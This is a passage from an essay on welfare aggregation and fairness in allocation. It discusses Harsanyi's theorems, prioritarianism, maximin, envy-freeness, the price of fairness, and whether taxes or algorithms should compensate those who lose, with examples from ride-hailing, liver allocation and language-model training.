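John Harsanyi gave the best-known arguments for the sum. In the first, from 1953, an observer ranks societies while having an equal chance of becoming anyone in them, taking on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) set out the assumptions in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The observer is sympathetic, and so judges each person's prospects by that person's own interests. The observer is also rational in the sense of maximizing expected utility, which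 is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. With an equal chance of being anyone, the observer's expected utility is the average of everyone's utility.

For the three people in the first section, the average is 8 under policy X and 7 under policy Y, so the observer picks X and accepts a one-in-three chance of ending up with a welfare of 1. Harsanyi's utilities already include attitudes to risk, so this choice is less reckless than it looks. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, an outcome has a utility of 0.6 if it is as good as a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Someone who dreads a bad life will give it a very low utility, which lowers the average for any policy that leaves a person with that life.

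Rawls denied that people behind a veil of ignorance would have any basis for assigning probabilities. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* develops a related objection to an argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak. To know their chances of ending up in each social class, people would have to know how many members each class would have under every principle they might choose, which is a lot to know about a whole society. The objection is weaker when the choice is between two policies whose effects researchers have already estimated.

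### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), does not use the observer. By then, many economists had abandoned the sum and accepted any social welfare function that matched the chooser's ethical views. Harsanyi proved that if three assumptions about prospects (sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities) hold, social welfare must be a sum of utilities.

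1. How good a prospect is for each person follows expected utility theory.
2. How good a prospect is overall also follows expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). An apple has utility 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the moral scale, two coconuts score 0 and two bananas score 1. The question is how to score an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob.

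Compare two ways of using a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. By the third assumption, the two tosses are equally good. The score for giving out both fruits must therefore equal the score for the apple alone plus the score for the strawberry alone.

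When Bob gets a coconut either way, only Ann's interests are at stake, so an apple is worth 60% as much as a banana for Ann. Likewise, a strawberry is worth 80% as much as a banana for Bob. A further principle, impartiality, holds that swapping two people's levels of welfare makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If Ann and Bob are equally well off when both have bananas, and equally well off when both have coconuts, then each banana contributes half a point. Ann's apple and Bob's strawberry therefore score 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 together.

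The coin tosses also show where the argument excludes concern about inequality. In the first toss, Ann and Bob both do well or both do badly. In the second, one always does much better than the other. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might prefer the first, but the third assumption forbids this because each person's chances are the same in both. Critics can therefore reject that assumption for risky prospects and keep it for certain outcomes, as Adler does. Others reject part of expected utility theory.

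### Whether the theorem is about welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum need not measure welfare. They measure how good risky prospects are for people, which may not increase in proportion to welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to 4.5. If one has 10 and the other has nothing, the utilities add up to only 3.2, although total welfare is the same. Harsanyi's assumptions are then compatible with a prioritarian ranking of welfare.

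To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi's defenders also need Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that the value of a prospect for a person is its expected welfare. On this view, keeping a welfare of 5 is no better than tossing a coin for 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this seems implausible at first, but they defend it indirectly. They argue that Harsanyi's assumptions and impartiality together require one attitude to risk for everyone, and that neutrality looks the least arbitrary.

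Another defence of the sum is that welfare may have no natural unit. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side or to the volume. If welfare is similar, we can define its units by which risks are worth taking, which makes utility and welfare the same. This defends the sum but weakens its implications, because the new units depend on how careful people should be. If they should take great care to avoid very low welfare, a gain to someone badly off will be large in these units, and maximizing the total will give the worse off some of the protection that prioritarians want.

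### People who gain less from the same money

Utilitarians often answer the charge that they neglect the poor by pointing to diminishing marginal utility. Money does more for people who have little, as with the two taxi passengers, so maximizing the total already favours them. But this holds only if people benefit from money in similar ways. In the opening example, extra money does less good the more a person has, yet the highest total gives the disabled person just 20 units. At an equal split, one more unit would do the other person twice as much good as it would do the disabled person. It would benefit them equally only if the other person had four times as much money.

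Sen used a similar example against utilitarianism in 1973, but it doesn't apply to every disability. A wheelchair may improve a person's life more than anything else the same money could buy, in which case a utilitarian would buy it first. The people at risk of losing out are those who gain less from each unit of help, such as the Kenyan widows who could not start a business with their transfers.

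The result also depends on how we measure welfare. One method counts the smallest changes in pleasure a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this method, a more sensitive person gains more welfare from the same rise in income.

Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) defended giving resources to whoever gains most. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. In another, spare resources can go either to advanced lessons for a gifted and passionate mathematician or to training that would bring a severely disabled person a trivial improvement. Harsanyi thought common sense favours the healthy patient and the mathematician.

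Most people, including most prioritarians, would probably agree about the antibiotic. If the healthy patient would gain 40 years and the other patient six months, a prioritarian would choose the other patient only if a month of life counted more than 80 times as much for that patient. The example is therefore evidence against absolute priority for the worst off, but it provides little evidence about moderate priority. The opening example is harder for a utilitarian because the difference in benefit is only two to one.

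Rawls objected more generally that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense to accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse toothache later, because the same person suffers and benefits. But when one person suffers so that another can benefit, the person who suffers is not compensated. Rawls connected this with Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means.

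Harsanyi replied that Kant's principle concerns using a person's body or abilities without proper concern for that person's interests. He distinguished this from denying someone a resource they had no prior right to because another person needs it more. He added that if refusing one person a small benefit treated them as a mere means, refusing another person a large benefit would do so even more. This reply is stronger for a donated liver, which no patient owns, than for a policy that takes away something a person already has.

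### Priority for the worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit named prioritarianism and popularized it in the 1990s. He contrasted it with the belief that inequality is bad in itself. That belief implies that an outcome would be better in at least one respect if the best-off people lost their advantages and nobody gained. Prioritarians need not accept this, because for them the importance of helping someone depends on how badly off that person is, not on how far they are behind others. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would even if nobody lived below them.

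Adler's version turns this into a formula by requiring several properties. An outcome ranks higher if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. The ranking treats everyone impartially, and people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. Moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the first person doesn't end up worse off than the second. Tiny changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking. Together, these properties lead to the formula in the first section, which passes each person's welfare through a flattening curve and adds the results.

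In the opening example, the square roots represent each person's diminishing marginal utility from money. Priority is a separate step that gives extra weight to the disabled person's welfare because that person has less of it, which raises their share from 20 to 50.

How far the disabled person's share rises depends on γ. At γ = ½ they get about 39 units, and at γ = 2 about 61. Critics object that nothing determines the right value of γ. Economists can use people's choices about their own money to estimate how quickly the value of extra money falls as a person gets richer, but those choices don't reveal how much extra weight a badly off stranger deserves. Prioritarians can fairly reply that utilitarians also choose a value, zero. But zero is at least easy to identify, whereas two prioritarians who agree about everything else can choose different values of γ and so recommend different policies.

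### Priority under risk

Prioritarians also have to decide whether to apply the curve to the welfare people end up with or to the welfare they can expect, and each choice causes problems. In the table below, a coin toss decides the welfare of two people.

| | Heads | Tails | Each person's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 9 and 9 | 0 and 0 | 4.5 |
| Option 2 | 7 and 1 | 1 and 7 | 4 |

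A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of final welfare prefers option 2, because its average score is 3.6, compared with 3 for option 1. But option 2 gives both people worse prospects, has a lower expected total, and always leads to inequality. Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, argues that little can be said for acts with these three faults. A prioritarian can still say that option 2 rules out the outcome in which both people have nothing.

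Applying the curve to expected welfare puts option 1 first but causes a different problem. Suppose two people can have 4.5 each for certain, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets nothing. The toss gives each an expected welfare of 5, so it scores higher. Yet however the coin lands, the same prioritarian will rank the result below 4.5 each.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that prioritarians overlook the difference between choices within one life and choices between lives. Suppose a patient has an even chance of a severe illness, which would leave their welfare at 2, or a mild one, which would leave it at 8. In advance, they can take either a drug that adds 1 unit if the illness is severe or one that adds 1 unit if it is mild. The patient could reasonably be indifferent between the drugs. A prioritarian doctor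 who judges final outcomes must choose the drug for the severe illness, as if the two illnesses affected two different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this extra concern for the worse outcome is right only when there are two people with competing interests.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that priority is a response to the separateness of persons. Prioritarians can also say that their view ranks outcomes and doesn't settle every question about how to act. When only one person's interests are involved, a doctor may have other reasons to follow that person's wishes. This is a good answer for a doctor but less useful to an algorithm designer, because a program acts only on its objective unless the designer adds those other reasons as constraints.

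### Maximin

Rawls's difference principle applies maximin to a society's institutions, so it gives the worst-off people absolute priority instead of extra weight. Harsanyi ridiculed maximin as a guide to personal decisions. It would make someone in New York turn down an excellent job in Chicago because the plane there might crash and kill them, however small the risk. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already stressed that a standard for distributing benefits is very different from a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and had set out to defend the standard on separate grounds. Rawls also never meant the principle to govern small-scale decisions such as which patient a doctor should treat, which weakens the antibiotic example. Harsanyi's remaining objection is that maximin requires a society to make any improvement it can to the worst-off person's life, however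 slight, even if many others lose their chance of higher education. Harsanyi conceded that the two theories would usually have similar implications in practice.

### Envy-freeness and equal budgets

All the rules so far compare one person's welfare with another's. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) separates two kinds of comparison. A utilitarian needs to compare gains and losses, as when someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy the music most. A supporter of maximin needs to compare levels, to find who is worst off, and a prioritarian needs to make both kinds of comparison. Harsanyi accepted that such judgements can easily be mistaken but thought them meaningful.

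Envy-freeness requires neither comparison, because we can check a division by asking each person only about their own preferences. The economist Duncan Foley proposed envy-freeness as a standard of fairness in 1967, and Hal Varian developed the theory in 1974.

Envy-freeness is closely linked to equal starting budgets. Suppose two people have ten coins each, and a shop sells ten loaves of bread and ten litres of milk at one coin apiece. The first person values a loaf at 3 and a litre at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. The first buys all the bread and the second all the milk. Neither envies the other, because each could have afforded the other's basket. Under standard assumptions, it is also impossible in a market like this to make one person better off without making another worse off. Envy-freeness can therefore appeal to people who object to unequal wealth but not to markets.

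However, envy-freeness alone allows waste. If each person instead received five loaves and five litres, nobody would envy anyone, but each basket would be worth 20 to its owner rather than 30. Throwing all the food away would also eliminate envy. Supporters therefore usually also require that no Pareto improvement remains.

Envy is harder to avoid when goods can't be divided. If two patients need one liver, whoever doesn't get it will envy the other. A lottery can give them equal chances but can't remove the envy afterwards. Side payments can always remove envy in theory, as with the two drivers and their trips, but they can't be used where payment is illegal or unacceptable. Researchers also study weaker standards, such as allowing envy only if removing one item from the envied share would eliminate it.

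Envy-freeness also ignores what people can do with their shares. In the opening example, both people want more money, so only an equal split is envy-free, and it leaves the disabled person with half the other's welfare. We could instead ask whether either person would rather have both the other's money and the other's body. If the same disability would halve the other person's welfare too, only the 80–20 split would pass. But most people's abilities differ in many ways, and nobody can transfer them, so a division that passes may not exist or may be very wasteful.

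### How much fairness can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the cost of using a fair rule as the share of total utility it gives up:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair rule) / highest total

In an example from communication networks, two cables lie end to end, and each can carry one unit of data. User 1 needs only the first cable, user 2 needs only the second, and user 3 needs both. Each user's utility equals the amount of data they can send.

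| Rule | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Proportional fairness | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 17% |
| Max-min fairness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |

Proportional fairness maximizes the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, so a transfer is an improvement if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. Max-min fairness is a form of leximin, applied after rescaling utilities so that everyone's best possible result is equal. Maximizing the total gives user 3 nothing because each unit of their data takes up space on two cables. Like the disabled person in the opening example, user 3 loses because they need more resources for the same benefit.

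Bertsimas and colleagues proved upper limits on the share of the maximum total benefit that is lost by choosing a fair allocation. For n people, the limit is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness. Both limits assume that everyone's best possible result is equally good and that the options form a continuous range, as when people can divide the resource or hold a lottery for it.

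| Number of people | Highest possible price, proportional fairness | Highest possible price, max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

The price of fairness in the network example equals the max-min limit for three people. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) tightens some of the other limits. Without a continuous range of options, the price of fairness can approach 100% even for two people. This happens, for instance, when a resource is worth 1 to either person if whole but almost nothing if split.

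In *The efficiency of fair division*, Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues estimate the price of envy-freeness, which is the highest possible total divided by the highest total that an envy-free division can achieve. For two people and divisible goods, this ratio is at most about 1.07, a loss of at most 6.7%. The worst case involves a cake that is part chocolate and part vanilla. The first person values the chocolate at 1 and the vanilla at 0, while the second values them at 0.73 and 0.27. The total is highest, at 1.27, when the first person gets all the chocolate and the second gets all the vanilla, but the second then envies the first. To remove the envy, the first person must give up about 32% of the chocolate, which lowers the total to 1.18.

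The loss can be much greater in a large group. In another of their examples, adapted here to 100 people and ten divisible items, ten people each want only one item, a different one for each person, and value it at 1. The other ninety value every item at 0.1. Giving the ten people their favourites produces a total of 10. But an envy-free division must give everyone at least a hundredth of the value they place on the whole collection. The ninety then need nine of the ten items between them to get 0.01 each, so the total can't exceed 1.9, a loss of 81%.

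For indivisible goods, the worst-case ratio is 1.5 for two people and grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. This ratio covers only cases where an envy-free division exists, so Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019) studied the same ratio for weaker standards that some division always meets.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be far smaller. In the taxi simulations by Lesmana and colleagues, protecting the worst-off driver reduced total earnings by less than 6%. The figures also depend on how we compare people's welfare. Caragiannis and colleagues set the value of the whole collection to 1 for everyone, and Bertsimas and colleagues derive their main limits for cases where everyone has the same best possible result. If we rescaled the disabled person's welfare this way, the difference between the two people would disappear, and max-min fairness would lead to an equal split instead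 of 80–20. People can check for envy without comparing welfare, but they need a comparison to calculate how much total welfare is lost by removing it.

A fair rule may also produce more welfare in practice if people reject the alternative. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals for rescheduling flights to minimize the total cost of delays, which added about $10 billion to American airlines' direct operating costs in the year to September 2008. Most of the proposals went unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out. A later paper, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012), considers how a designer should choose an objective when both efficiency and fairness matter.

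### Choosing the sum because it is easier

Engineers may also maximize the sum for technical reasons. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, design methods for distributing aid without revealing applicants' private information. They use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a program's output. Programs usually do this by adding random noise, and they need more noise if one person's data can change the output a lot.

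Jacobsen and Kohli measure each person's welfare from 0 to 1 and maximize the sum. They acknowledge that this treats a population with half at 1 and half at 0 as no worse than one with everybody at 0.5. But alternatives such as the minimum or the product of everyone's welfare are much harder to keep private, because one person can change them far more. If one person among a thousand drops from 0.5 to 0, the average falls by only 0.0005, while the minimum and the product both fall to 0, however well off the others are. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore call the sum a natural starting point and leave the other objectives to future work.

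Whether a program maximizes the sum of welfare or favors the worse off affects who gets help. In the model, aid adds the same amount to anyone's welfare, up to the maximum of 1. If aid adds 0.2, a person at 0 and a person at 0.8 gain equally, so maximizing the sum gives no reason to help the first before the second. When the program chooses individuals, it still starts with those whose welfare is lowest. But when it chooses whole groups, such as districts, it ranks them by the share of members above 0.8. A district where everyone is at 0.7 then ranks the same as one where everyone is at 0, and random noise may decide which receives the aid.

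## Whether the algorithm or the tax system should protect those who lose

A government can care deeply about the worse off and still want every agency and company to maximize an unweighted total, provided that its taxes and benefits redistribute the gains. On this view, an app may send its taxis to whoever will pay most, and the tax system should look after the people who can't afford one. Unlike the compensation test, this argument depends on the redistribution actually happening.

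### Why a fairness rule can cost more than a tax

*Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves a version of this for public programmes whose benefits depend on income. Suppose a city must choose between two transport schemes that cost the same.

| | Benefit to a poorer person | Benefit to a richer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
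| Scheme A | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Scheme B | 250 | 50 | 300 |

Scheme B favours the poorer person, but the city could instead build A, raise the richer person's tax by 250 and cut the poorer person's by 150. Both would be exactly as well off as under B, and the city would have 100 left over. Neither would have a new reason to work less. Under B, someone who moves from the lower income to the higher one loses 200 in benefits. With A and the tax changes, they gain 200 in benefits but pay 400 more in tax, so they also lose 200.

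For any number of incomes, the new tax is

new tax = old tax + benefit under A − benefit under B

with each term taken at the same income. Everyone then has the same amount to spend at every income they might choose to earn, so they work as much as before, and revenue rises by the difference between the two totals. Utilitarians, prioritarians and supporters of maximin can all accept the result, because nobody is worse off and there is money to spare.

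Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, make the same argument about legal rules. A 30% income tax combined with a rule that takes another 1% of high earners' income discourages work as much as a 31% tax, and the rule also distorts the activity it regulates.

A fare rule would have the same effect. Suppose a ride costs 10 to provide, and each of two riders takes 200 − 10p rides a year at a fare of p. At a fare of 10, each takes 100 rides and has a surplus of 500. The city then requires the app to charge the poorer rider 8 and the richer rider 14, and the app still breaks even.

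| | Poorer rider's gain | Richer rider's gain | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay 10 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Fares of 8 and 14 | 720 | 180 | 0 |
| Both pay 10, the richer pays 320 in tax and the poorer receives 220 | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| The same, with the remainder split equally | 770 | 230 | 0 |

Under the fare rule, earning more costs a rider 540 in lost surplus, just as it would under the tax. But the rule also wastes 100, because the poorer rider takes 20 extra rides that are worth less than they cost and the richer rider gives up 40 that are worth more than they cost.

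Kaplow and Shavell's example is a law that makes rich people pay higher damages for accidents, so that the poorest gain $500 and people earning $100,000 lose $1,000. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the law wastes an average of $250 a person, because the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Raising the income tax rate from 20% to 21.5%, with larger payments to the poor, would redistribute just as much without wasting the $250.

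Some rules may not redistribute at all. Kaplow and Shavell point out that when the parties have a contract, prices generally adjust to offset the rule. Something similar happened with Uber's fare increases, which raised drivers' hourly earnings only temporarily.

### What the argument assumes

Usher's *Why The Legal System Is Not Necessarily Less Efficient* calls this the efficiency-only doctrine and notes that not everyone in law and economics accepts it. Even if the doctrine is right, it justifies only algorithms that maximize total welfare. In the Prague simulation, Liftago's own prices raised its profit but lowered total welfare, so taxes would have had less to redistribute.

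The government must also be willing to adjust its taxes when an algorithm changes who gains. Hylland and Zeckhauser imagine a single decision that covers both taxes and programmes. They acknowledge that real governments decide piece by piece, and that if the decisions were completely independent, people who want redistribution should seek it in both. Kaplow and Shavell add that tax policymakers need to know about any large distributive effects of legal rules. An algorithm's distributive effects can be hard to discover. British drivers had to request their own records before researchers could work out how Uber was dividing the fares.

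An income tax can compensate the losers only if their income identifies them. If a programme helps some people on a given income and not others, Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that the tax can't correct the difference, and that a society averse to inequality should then give up some of the total benefit for a more even spread. One odd consequence is that a utilitarian might choose the programme with the largest benefits for the rich if every available programme reaches a random half of each income group and total benefits are about equal. The rich can best bear the risk of being left out, and taxes can offset their average advantage.

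Finally, the tax system protects those who lose only if the transfers are made. Weitzman wrote in 1977, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, that the necessary compensation is "practically never paid". It may also be harder to win political support for cash than for help in kind. Hylland and Zeckhauser suggest that richer voters may be more willing to subsidize poor people's housing than to give them the same amount in cash.

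How serious these failures are depends on what the transfers are for. Kaplow and Shavell care about the overall distribution of income, not what particular people deserve. If taxes produced the right distribution, their argument would hold even if a driver who lost from surge pricing got nothing while another low earner got more. Someone who thinks the driver is owed compensation will find that inadequate.

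### When equal rations beat prices

Weitzman asked whether a market price or an equal ration is better at getting a scarce good to the people who need it most. Need here means the amount a person would buy if all incomes were equal. In the invented example below, 20 units are available, and an extra pound is worth three times as much to the poorer people as to the richer ones.

| | Need | Equal ration | Bought at the market price |
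|---|---|---|---|
| Richer, high need | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Poorer, high need | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Richer, low need | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Poorer, low need | 4 | 5 | 2 |

At the market price, a poorer person who needs 6 gets less than a richer person who needs 4. Weitzman measures each method's failure by the average squared gap between what people need and what they get, which is 1 for the ration and 4 for the price. If the needs were 8 and 2 instead, the average would rise to 9 for the ration but stay at 4 for the price, so the price would be better.

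The general formula is

advantage of prices = variance of need − (Bp)² × variance of the value of money

where p is the market price and B measures how strongly demand responds to it. Prices work better when needs differ widely and incomes don't. A government could test this with sales data. Prices win if more than half of the variation in purchases remains among people with the same income.

The formula measures only how well the distribution of a good matches people's needs. Weitzman intends it for goods such as medical care, legal aid and basic food, whose fair distribution a society may value for its own sake. The formula ignores where buyers' money goes, which Weitzman concedes may matter more than anything else.

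### Prices when money is worth more to some people

*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) includes money in its analysis. It studies a designer who controls one market and can't see who is poor, but knows how well people's behaviour in that market indicates who is.

An early draft of *Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2018) gives a simple example with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. Each seller owns one item, and people's values for an item are spread evenly from 0 to, say, 100. Suppose a unit of money is worth four times as much to a seller as to a buyer. Sellers will then accept less money for their items, so supply and demand balance at a price of only 20. The table compares this outcome with a price floor and with a policy that charges buyers more than it pays for each item and divides the difference equally among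 all sellers.

| | Price of 20 | Price floor of 25 | Buyers pay 50, sellers get 12.5 per sale plus 18.75 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers who buy | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Buyers' average gain | 32 | 28.1 | 12.5 |
| Sellers' average gain | 32 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Sum | 64 | 65.6 | 100 |

The floor leaves a quarter of the sellers without a sale, but the higher price slightly more than makes up for it. In a September 2018 revision, Dworczak and colleagues prove that rationing sellers improves on the market price in this example only if money is worth more than three times as much to them. This assumes that the designer can't pay people just for signing up, or set a price at which even the most reluctant seller gains. The equal payment does far better because buyers fund it and every seller receives it, including those who sell nothing. It also reduces the buyers' gain by more than half.

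Equal payments can't separate poor sellers from rich ones. The published study finds that price controls may be worthwhile despite the rationing if inequality on one side of the market is large and people's behaviour reveals it. Dworczak's *Inequality and Market Design* shows that when buyers' willingness to pay is evenly spread and everyone shares the revenue equally, rationing can be best only if the average welfare weight at some level of willingness to pay is more than twice the average for all buyers.

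Suppose a tenth of buyers are poor and have a welfare weight of 4, and the rest have a weight of 0.67, so the average is 1. If willingness to pay depends only on taste, the average weight is 1 at every level of willingness to pay, and a single price is best. But if the poor make up half of the people who would pay around 30, the average weight in that group is 2.33. The designer might then offer a cheap option that buyers may not get and an expensive one that is guaranteed. Rich buyers would choose the guarantee, and their payments would help fund the discount.

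Regulators could also redistribute through personalized prices. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto, 2024) finds that grouping a monopolist's customers in the best way for redistribution leads the monopolist to charge richer people more. But this grouping may also increase the monopolist's profit at the expense of customers as a whole.

### Income taxes and market rules together

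These studies don't refute the case for taxes, because the designer in them has no control over taxes. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), which studies the allocation of a single type of good, makes the same restriction. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, remove it and let one planner choose both. They find that the income tax is enough on its own if three conditions hold:

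1. People's tastes don't affect how much an extra pound is worth to them.
2. Welfare weights depend only on people's ability to earn.
3. Tastes and earning ability are unrelated.

If any of the three fails, intervening in the market can help. Suppose two people each have an income of £20,000 a year, and one of them needs medicine costing £6,000. With logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth 1.43 times as much to the sick person, who has only £14,000 left for everything else. An income tax treats the two alike because their incomes are the same, but a subsidy for medicine reaches the one who needs it.

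A small subsidy also wastes very little. In the fare example, cutting the poorer rider's fare by 1 helps that rider by 105 and wastes 5. Cutting it by 2 helps by 220 and wastes 20. Doligalski and colleagues find that when people must keep a minimum amount for other spending, the best policy subsidizes small purchases of the good and taxes large ones, alongside a strongly redistributive income tax. Their detailed results come from a model with only two levels of ability, in which the less able can't earn anything, so the results show that market rules can improve on taxes alone but not by how much.

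The second condition rules out many ordinary ideas of fairness. Saez and Stantcheva's 2016 test of tax reforms lets a government set welfare weights directly instead of deriving them from a sum of utilities. Suppose two people have the same income, one from long hours of work and the other from an inheritance. A government that considers the worker more deserving could give them weights of 1.2 and 0.8. Moving 10 from the heir to the worker would then count as a gain of 4, even if both would enjoy the money equally. The tax office can act on this judgement because it can tell wages from inheritances, but it can't act on differences it doesn't observe.

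### Drivers: a loss that taxes can partly reach

In Houston, riders gained enough from surge pricing to compensate drivers and Uber in full and still keep about 25 cents a trip. Many of the drivers had low incomes, so more generous support for low earners, funded by higher-income taxpayers, would reach them.

But it would not depend on how much they lost. An income tax treats a driver who earns 25,000 in 2,500 hours the same as one who earns it in 1,250 hours. In Guangzhou, full-time drivers lost from surge pricing while part-timers earned more, so hours would help identify who needs compensation. The platform records drivers' hours, but the tax office usually doesn't.

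Dworczak and colleagues suggested in the September 2018 draft that ride-hailing companies could widen the gap between fares and drivers' pay to fund a benefit such as health insurance for all drivers, which riders would then be paying for. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the scheme could go bankrupt if people signed up as drivers just for the insurance. The alternative is to set a minimum for drivers' pay per trip, which would mostly help those who drive the longest hours but would also make drivers wait longer between trips.

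None of the studies of Houston, Guangzhou or Britain describes a fund that passes passengers' gains to the drivers who lost. The closest arrangements are Lyft's guarantee of 70% of weekly fares and Uber's promise of the national living wage. The companies pay for both, and neither depends on how much a driver lost when the algorithm changed.

### Patients: a loss that money can't make good

A health service knows who is waiting for a liver, so it can identify the losers. Hylland and Zeckhauser note that programmes for an easily recognized group, such as accident victims, can be more efficient than ones that depend on income. The main problem is that money can't compensate a patient who dies on the list or give a survivor back the years lost to illness.

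The patients who gain are those who receive a liver sooner. They can't give any of their extra years of life to the patients who lose, and paying those patients instead would come close to buying an organ. Dworczak and colleagues describe Iran's market for kidneys as the only legal one. Taxpayers could replace some of the earnings of patients too ill to work, as disability benefits do, but those benefits depend on the illness, not on the patient's place in the ranking.

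The allocation rule itself therefore has to protect these patients. The British scheme already sets aside some livers for people with variant syndromes. Giving more weight to younger patients or to long waits would extend this approach. The fare example doesn't count against this, because no tax could produce the same result more efficiently.

### Users: a loss that no tax office can see

A tax return doesn't record whether a language model gave someone poor answers. Two people with the same income may get answers of very different quality, and neither may know it. The users who gain may also live under a different government from those who lose, in which case no single tax authority could move money between them.

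The winners sometimes gain too little to compensate the losers. In the earlier voting example, their total gain is less than a third of the losers' total loss. If each loser lost 1 instead of 5, the winners could repay them in full and still keep a third of their gain. Even then, the company would have to collect the money through its prices and pay it out as refunds, which satisfied users could also claim. If the company knew enough to identify the users it served badly, it could usually give them better answers instead. Where one answer must serve everyone, guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare during training is more practical than repaying them afterwards. None of the research on shared models described earlier mentions an institution that pays users for such losses.

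A model trained on average ratings can even weaken the transfers meant to compensate the people it harms. If the college chatbot stops mentioning the Pell Grant, some low-income students will never apply, and a larger grant won't help them.
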